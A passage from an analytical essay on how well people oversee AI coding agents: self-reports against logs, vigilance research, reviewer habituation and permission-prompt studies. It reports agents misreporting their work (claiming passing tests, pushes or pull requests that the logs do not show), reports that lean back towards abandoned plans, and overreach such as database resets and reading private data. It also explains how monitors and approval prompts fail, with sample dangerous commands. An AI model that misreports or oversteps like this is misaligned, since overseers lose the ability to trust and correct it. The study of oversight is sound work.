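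F1 = 2 × (correctly listed actions) ÷ (listed actions + logged actions)

The mean F1 was 0.20. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 also depends on how many actions the reader lists. If the model turned a four-claim report into four correct actions, it would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13 against 59 logged actions, close to the actual median of 0.14. So this result, too, mostly reflects how short the reports are. No people took part, and an operator who knows the code and the request might infer more than a model that sees only the report.

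The individual claims are more worrying. A human coder compared 99 of the claims that had gone to the model with their session logs, and these three had no support there:

| Claim in the self-report | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Reads and text searches over the test files, but no test runner |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Reads, three edits and a `git status`, but no push |
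| "Created PR #117." | Eleven commands inspecting an automated build, then file reads, but no command to create a pull request |

An unsupported claim can still be true, for example if the operator ran the tests in another window, but nothing the agent did in the session established it. Outcomes such as passing tests or a fixed bug made up 32% of all claims, and operators are most likely to act on these. Developers also complain about misreporting by coding agents in everyday use.

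It is unclear how common unsupported claims are. The human coder found support for 36% of the 99 claims and the model judge for 67%. Their agreement, as Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human coder's result doesn't give a general rate, because the sample excluded every claim that the simple rules could match. The model judged 35% of claims unsupported across the whole dataset, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that number. They still use the judge's matches to calculate omission, arguing that a lenient judge can only make omission look lower than it is.

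### Reports that lean towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether self-reports resemble the original plan when the agent has abandoned it. They turned the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of six action types and compared them using the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. With |*P*| and |*R*| for the lengths of the plan and the report, they defined

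divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) ÷ |*P*|

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) ÷ |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) ÷ |*R*|

Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out every planned step in order, and 1 when it carried out none. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but it reads two files, edits one and stops. It then reports an edit and a test run. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Both steps in the report appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

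On average, agents abandoned 28% of their stated steps. Their reports did not generally favour the plan. In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 39% of sessions. But repair rose with divergence, and going from a fully executed plan to a fully abandoned one was associated with an increase of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports lean back towards the plan when the agent departs from it.

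Part of this result follows from the definitions. If divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any steps that the report shares with the plan are also in the log. Repair can therefore be positive only when divergence is above 0, whatever the agent writes. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, which barely changed the estimate, but that doesn't remove this dependence. Repeating the analysis with reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the effect comes from the agents' writing. For now, the claim that agents write abandoned plans back into their reports is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlation suggests.

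In this study, divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Operators can see both the plan and the actions during the run, but a mismatch between them was not a warning sign. Agents often have good reasons to change course once they have read the code. They also don't have a single plan to depart from. In sessions with both a task list and plans in prose, the two agreed with a mean F1 of only 0.275.

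Divergence would be a poor way to detect overreach because it counts only the planned steps that are missing. An agent that completed its whole plan and also reset the database would score a perfect 0. Later code edits are also a limited test of whether something went wrong, since a deleted database leaves no lines for the developer to correct.

The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code. Nobody reading a closing message could notice a difference that small, so an incomplete report isn't a useful warning either.

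### Watching the log as it grows

An operator who watches live can read the log before the agent reports on its own work. In the invoice session, this is the only way to learn of the reset before the turn ends. Live watching helps less with the claim "All tests pass", because the operator has to notice that the test command is missing. That is hard while other commands scroll past. It is much easier to search the log for the test runner afterwards. Since the log remains useful after the run, live watching adds only the chance to act sooner.

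The study can't show that operators would use that chance well, because it measured what the records contain, not what people notice in them. Researchers have separately tested how people read agents' traces. The study's results also may not apply to agents outside programming, because every session came from a single collection of coding work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces should flag any outcome an agent claims when the log shows no action verifying it. For a claim about tests, this might only require checking whether a test command ran. Less standard claims would require a better judge than theirs, which marked 37 of the 63 claims as supported where the human coder found no support.

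The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a Claude Code feature called "You should know", which is off by default. A second agent rereads the conversation from time to time and points out something the operator may have missed, such as a questionable result. This agent sees the main conversation and its tool results but has no tools, so it can't check what a script deletes or look up what a subagent did.

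## Why attention fades when deviations are rare

Even when the terminal shows every tool call, the operator has to be looking at the right moment and be willing to object. Harmful tool calls are rare, so there is usually nothing to object to. Since the Second World War, psychologists have used radar screens, simulated cockpits and X-ray images to study how people watch for rare events. They have found several reasons why people miss these events, and a remedy that addresses one reason may not address the others.

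### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and wanted to succeed, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in steps and reported its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on military crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Many later experiments found the same decline, called the *vigilance decrement*. It was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

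People detect fewer signals the longer they watch, but they still catch many of them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how they were doing, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

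In a 1958 experiment that the review describes, 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced the vigilance decrement. People watching coding agents are also interrupted often, because most turns are short and the operator reads the result and writes a new prompt after each one. So the decrement should matter mostly during the rare turns that run for most of an hour.

### Operators who can't tell and operators who have stopped objecting

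An operator may miss a deviation because it looks like ordinary work, or may suspect a problem but let it pass. *Signal detection theory* separates these cases using the *hit rate*, the share of deviations the operator flags, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions the operator flags.

The theory assumes that every action arouses some degree of suspicion. Harmless actions form a bell curve along this scale, and deviations form another, equally wide but further up. The curves overlap, because some harmless commands look alarming and some harmful ones look dull. The operator objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

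d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(69%) = 0.5 and z(16%) = −1. An operator who flags 69% of deviations and 16% of harmless actions therefore has d′ = 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 and c = −(0.5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.25. If the same operator becomes more reluctant to flag actions and c rises to 1.25, the hit rate falls to 31% and the false alarm rate to 2%, even though their ability to recognise deviations, d′, hasn't changed.

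| Invented operator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects readily | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Has stopped objecting | 31% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Can't tell | 31% | 31% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Objects readily, but looks at only 45% of actions | 31% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Three of these operators catch 31% of deviations, so the hit rate alone isn't enough to identify what is wrong. Clearer output or more knowledge of the project would help the operator who can't tell when an action is a deviation, but would do little for the one who has doubts and keeps quiet. The operator who often looks away judges each action they see exactly as the one who objects readily does, but the formulas give them a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. *The vigilance decrement* warns of this confusion. Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch lose sensitivity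 or only become reluctant to respond, and many of the experiments can't rule out that they had stopped looking.

Reluctance can be reasonable. Suppose that 3 of every 1,000 actions are deviations. At c = 0.25, the operator would object to about 158 harmless actions in order to catch two deviations. At c = 1.25, they would object to 23 and catch one. If *p* is the share of actions that are deviations, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

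c = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss] ÷ d′

With *p* = 0.003 and d′ = 1.5, the operator who has stopped objecting is right if a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless objection. The one who objects readily is right if it is about 230 times as bad. For a deleted production database, the ratio is surely far higher. At 1,000 to 1, the best criterion is −0.73, at which the operator catches 93% of deviations but also objects to 49% of harmless actions. No operator would keep that up for long. d′ = 1.5 is only an illustration, but when deviations are rare and sensitivity is moderate, an operator careful enough to catch most deviations will object too often to be tolerable to work with.

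### Rare targets

People become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers searched displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, a shift in criterion of 1.80 standard deviations. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (0.13). Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from untrained volunteers. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, which may be a sign of publication bias, so 1.80 is probably too high, though the direction of the effect is much more certain.

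In most of these experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, which is more often than a coding agent seriously deviates. Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets using a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

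Feedback also affects the criterion shift, which was about one standard deviation larger when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right. Being told "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times evidently teaches people to expect nothing. A coding agent's operator rarely gets such quick confirmation, since a harmless step and an unnoticed deviation may look the same. Laboratory figures with feedback may therefore overstate the effect on operators. When people judge items one at a time without feedback, they sometimes become stricter as bad items get rarer, and count borderline cases as bad. In search tasks, though, removing feedback mostly weakened or eliminated the usual effect.

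Reluctance may not be the whole explanation either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. These observers would be closer to the operator in the table above who often looks away than to the one who has stopped objecting.

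### Reliable automation and other work

A person who can rely on a machine has good reason to look elsewhere, especially when they have other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this on 40 people using a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

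*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the same kind of experiment, describes the method in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The routine always caught 14 of them for some participants and 9 for others. For a third group, it alternated between 14 and 9. All participants knew the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but the experimenters also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

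The group with alternating reliability soon detected more than 80% of the failures that the automated routine missed. Detection stayed low in both groups with constant reliability, and, surprisingly, did not differ significantly between the group whose routine caught 14 malfunctions and the group whose routine caught 9. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability groups improved but never caught up with the alternating group. In the 1993 experiments, the gap between constant and variable reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

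This last result is evidence that people can supervise a machine well when they have nothing else to do, at least while failures come every few minutes. But operators of coding agents usually have other work, since freeing up their time is much of the point of using an agent. The agent also behaves consistently from one hour to the next, like the constant routines. A routine in these experiments missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas an agent may go for days without a serious deviation. Complacency should be worse when failures are that rare, but this is an uncertain extrapolation because the experiments didn't test it.

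### Losing track of the work

An operator who looks back at the output after ten minutes may not understand what the agent is doing. Human-factors researchers use the term *situation awareness* for perceiving the relevant facts about a system and knowing what they mean. When an expert system failed during a laboratory navigation task, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People lost less awareness when they had kept more control of the task. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware and less likely to be able to take over.

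In signal detection terms, an operator who loses track of the work also loses sensitivity, because they no longer know what a harmless step looks like. In the invoice session, an operator who had followed the agent's edits and seen the test fail twice might have found it odd that the next command was a reset script. An operator who had just come back from another window would have seen only a script between two test runs.

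Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants. Operators taking over manual control sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early because they needed that time to build up a picture of the process's current state. Someone called in to deal with a sudden fault has to make decisions without that picture. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

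Bainbridge's best-known irony is that designers install a computer because it makes decisions better than a person, then ask a person to make sure it is deciding well. She called this an "impossible task" because, if the computer works faster and takes more factors into account, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge relied on other people's experiments, and in places she claimed more than they showed. She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, but Mackworth's subjects lost about a tenth of their accuracy in that time. Whether monitoring is the "impossible task" she described also depends on the kind of deviation. To see that an agent has touched a database it was told to leave alone, an operator needs to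 know the instruction and what the command does, but needn't be a better programmer than the agent. Checking why the agent restructured a function in a particular way, as fast as the edits appear, is much closer to the situation Bainbridge had in mind.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They add that the operator is both the user who wants the result and the overseer who is supposed to question how the agent gets it. Each objection delays the operator's own work, so the operator may be more reluctant to risk a false alarm than a dedicated inspector would be. The position paper draws largely on the older automation research and developers' own accounts, so it supports the analogy between older automation and AI agents but doesn't independently test it.

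### Reviewers of agents' pull requests

The closest thing to field evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that someone reviews before they are added to a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The reviews were made over seven months in 2025 on public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars.

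| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience, and inline comments fell by 22%. Comparing the early and late halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval increased for 52% of reviewers, decreased for 28% and didn't change for 20%.

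The study covers review after the agent has finished, when reviewers can look at the changes for as long as they like and no one has merged them yet. It therefore does not measure how quickly people notice deviations in live output. If people relax even under these easier conditions, it would be surprising if they stayed alert while watching a scrolling terminal.

But the reviewers may have been right to relax. The agents were updated during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it. Yu and colleagues still favour habituation as the explanation, though they acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality. They found that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' work rose. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming lenient about everything, but the same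 pattern would appear if the agents had improved. The median pull request didn't shrink, so later changes weren't simply shorter, but they could still have been better.

Yu and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each reviewer and found that approval followed the number of reviews more closely than the calendar date. This is only weak evidence against the explanation that agents improved, because a person's review count and the date always rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Their main argument is that reviewers put in less effort. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before. But better code would also produce this pattern, since reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write about. The median time between a pull request opening and its review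 also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though most of that was probably time in a queue.

Signal detection theory shows why approval figures alone can't establish whether agents are producing fewer flaws or reviewers are catching a smaller share of them. Take a hypothetical reviewer with sensitivity d′ = 1.5 and criterion c = 1.25, who requests changes to 31% of flawed pull requests and 2% of sound ones. If about 31% of all pull requests were flawed, this reviewer would request changes to 11.2% of the total. That rate would drop to 5.6% if the flawed share fell to 12% and the reviewer stayed the same. It would also drop to 5.6% if the flawed share stayed at 31% but the reviewer's criterion rose to about 1.7, so that they caught only 16% of the flaws.

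Separating these explanations requires knowing which items are bad, for instance by planting them. Experiments with permission prompts have done this, and the catch rate fell over a session. Habituation probably accounts for part of the rise in approvals as well, but nobody can tell how much from these data.

### What carries over to a terminal

A radar blip disappears within moments, but a command in a terminal stays visible until other output pushes it off the screen, and the operator can then scroll back to it. This should considerably reduce the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that people detect longer-lasting signals more often, though the benefit levels off at about four seconds. By 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detection doesn't decline over a watch at all if signals stay in view.

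People miss rare targets more often even when the targets stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images remain on the screen until the viewer moves on. Yet trained radiologists are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, as are airport screeners, according to research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

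Letting people correct their last answer can help them catch targets they noticed too late. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the observers had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. The study was small, with ten people in each group, and later researchers have found the rarity effect harder to eliminate.

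An operator at a permission prompt can make the same slip, pressing Enter and noticing the problem half a second later. The correction key in the experiment fixed the error completely, but the operator's command is already running by then, and scrolling back to reread it doesn't restore the deleted sample customers.

Operators have also usually chosen the task and care about the result, unlike volunteers watching a pointer for two hours. Motivation alone is unlikely to help much, since the attention of wartime radar crews faded even though they were highly motivated, and Mackworth's appeals to try harder didn't work. Choosing the task helps more because operators know enough about it to guess which steps are risky. They can look up when the agent reaches a database migration, whereas a radar observer has no idea when a submarine will surface.

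In one respect, the laboratory tasks were probably easier than an operator's. Mackworth's subjects knew they were looking for a double step, and Fleck and Mitroff's knew they were looking for a tool. An operator has to recognise deviations that nobody described in advance, including some they never imagined an agent would try.

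## Approving commands one at a time

With permission prompts, the operator approves or refuses one command at a time. This is the easiest part of the operator's job to measure, because a researcher can insert a dangerous command and count how many people refuse it.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't show it, because nearly every prompt is for a harmless command. If 3 prompts in 1,000 involve a deviation, an operator who catches every deviation still approves 99.7% of prompts.

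Many users take steps to avoid the prompts. In June, about half of active terminal users had an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, which approves later commands of the same kind in advance. Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to an agent.

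### One dangerous command per session

To measure what people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

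Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

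A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. They tended to let through the same commands as auto mode, so someone answering prompts this way would add little as a second check.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but some of the fall could reflect which testers got that far, since those who click through quickly may also get through more prompts. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

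Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what such fatigue would do to a system that decides when to ask for approval. The simulated reviewer's reliability after ℓ prompts is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, and asking about only 64% of actions let 42% through. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early in the session. Fewer prompts might prevent the fall from 17% to 5%, but avoiding fatigue alone would not raise the catch rate above 17%.

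### Unable to tell, or not reading

The signal detection formulas need a false alarm rate as well as a hit rate, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. As an illustration, the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse can stand in for it:

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

c = −(−1.10 − 1.88) ÷ 2 = 1.49

These values don't describe any real group of people, because the hit rate comes from testers and the refusal rate comes from users. Some refusals also aren't false alarms, since some users will have refused real deviations. If the true false alarm rate were 1%, d′ would be 1.23 and c would be 1.71.

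The operator may be leaving most prompts unread. Taken at face value, the two refusal rates mean that the operator is reluctant to object and poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, but the poor sensitivity is doubtful because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An operator who reads only 15% of prompts, and refuses 90% of the dangerous commands and 20% of the harmless ones among those, would produce almost exactly the same rates. That operator's d′ is 2.1 on the prompts they read.

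### How far to trust the study

The testers had little reason to care about the outcome because neither the code nor the environment was theirs. Someone who noticed a destructive command could reasonably have approved it anyway. Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more often. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and operators should do worse with commands that look routine. Even if having something at stake tripled the refusal rate, operators would catch only 41%, less than half of what auto mode caught.

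Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published the study to justify a new default. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) readily accepted that auto mode beats constant approval. He pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting prompt injection.

The 89% probably overstates how well auto mode performs. The March version missed nine of 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic's own staff, or 17%. With so small a sample, the underlying miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. A blatantly dangerous command that the user never asked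 for doesn't test this weakness.

The study also compares auto mode with how people typically answer prompts, which differs from careful review. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severity 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

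Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose that in each mode, 12 of every 10,000 sessions contain serious unrequested harm, and the pipeline flags all 12. If it flags 190 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 500 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the shares are 12/190 = 6.3% and 12/500 = 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. This could happen if the pipeline also flags auto mode sessions because of blocked commands. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates.

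Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic was advising people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and if they followed that advice, the manual sessions had access to more production databases. Auto mode sessions probably run longer without a break, which gives each one more chances to go wrong and could bias the comparison in the other direction. The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, where both were given the same test.

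### Prompts nobody reads

If the testers mostly failed to read the prompt, people who are looking for trouble should do far better on similar commands. A browser game offers a rough comparison. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs, in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but the rate varied a lot by type:

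| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /` | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | `curl` to an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Reading outside the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% |

Players refused 88% of obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 14% of clearly dangerous ones. The commands weren't identical, and people who choose to play a security game may know more about security than most. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to expect them. The testers had no warning and saw only one dangerous command. Most of them could probably have recognised it if they had read it as suspiciously as the players did.

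Suspicion also led players to block safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which only clears old build output, 45% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Developers' accounts also suggest that many prompts get little attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

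A 13.6% catch rate for a blatant command is surprisingly low if nearly half of operators read prompts carefully. Either people overestimate how careful they are, or they are careful only when their own work is at stake. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But an operator has to read enough of a prompt to recognize such a request, and someone clicking from habit won't read that far. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign of what the user wants.

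Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. The share for any single kind of action was lower, from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so most developers don't often approve all seven kinds this way.

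Knowing about the risks doesn't appear to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% had approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents barely changed the association. Perhaps people who delegate more also hear about more problems, and the adjustment didn't fully capture this. Either way, further warnings about what agents can do seem unlikely to make operators read more prompts.

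Unread prompts also contribute to real damage. Zhong and colleagues found that user review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31, so at least six reports involved both problems.

### Prompts that the text can't settle

Like the reset command in the invoice session, `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do, as Zhong and colleagues point out. Even a simple edit can be hard to read. In one of their examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the approval prompt showed a shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The user chose to stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file in place.

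Players in the browser game most often missed `npm run analyze`, approving it 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever command the project's configuration file stores under the name "analyze", and in the game that command sent data to an outside server. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code. The game displayed the suspicious script in the agent's history, just above the prompt, but many players evidently judged the familiar command on its own.

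In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each one a safe twin with the same request and the same command. Only the code inside the tool that the command runs was different. An approver that sees just the request and the command cannot tell the twins apart, so its d′ on these pairs is zero, however carefully it reads. It can allow both and let the harm happen, or block both and obstruct harmless work.

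The researchers tested automated approvers, with no people involved. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so this wasn't auto mode as Anthropic ships it. A stricter approver that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the tasks' safe counterparts. When the same approver also received the results of a trial run of the command in a sandbox, harm fell to 7.8% and it blocked only 1.0% of the safe counterparts.

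A person at the same prompt would face the same problem, though an operator who wrote the project's build script may remember what it deletes. That knowledge won't help with a script the agent has just changed, or with an outside package. Willison gives the example of a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some "model files" before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, and he isn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop it.

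The best evidence on what a prompt should show human reviewers comes from office work. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

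Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information. The values of d′ and c below follow from the refusal rates, which in this experiment come from the same people:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
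| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

More information made people better at telling the requests apart, but also more likely to refuse any request. Whether the summary worked better than the full log is uncertain. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Prompts with the summary took 33 seconds each to judge, twice as long as those with the short description, so 50 of them would take an operator about 27 minutes. A more informative prompt may therefore help only if the software asks less often, because operators who don't read a one-line prompt are unlikely to read a page-long one.

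### Clear requests that people still approve

Even a prompt that people can understand may not stop a deviation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

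One group approved every action individually. For another, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The last group set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
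|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with the model was less certain. Some of the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but excluding them gave a similar result.

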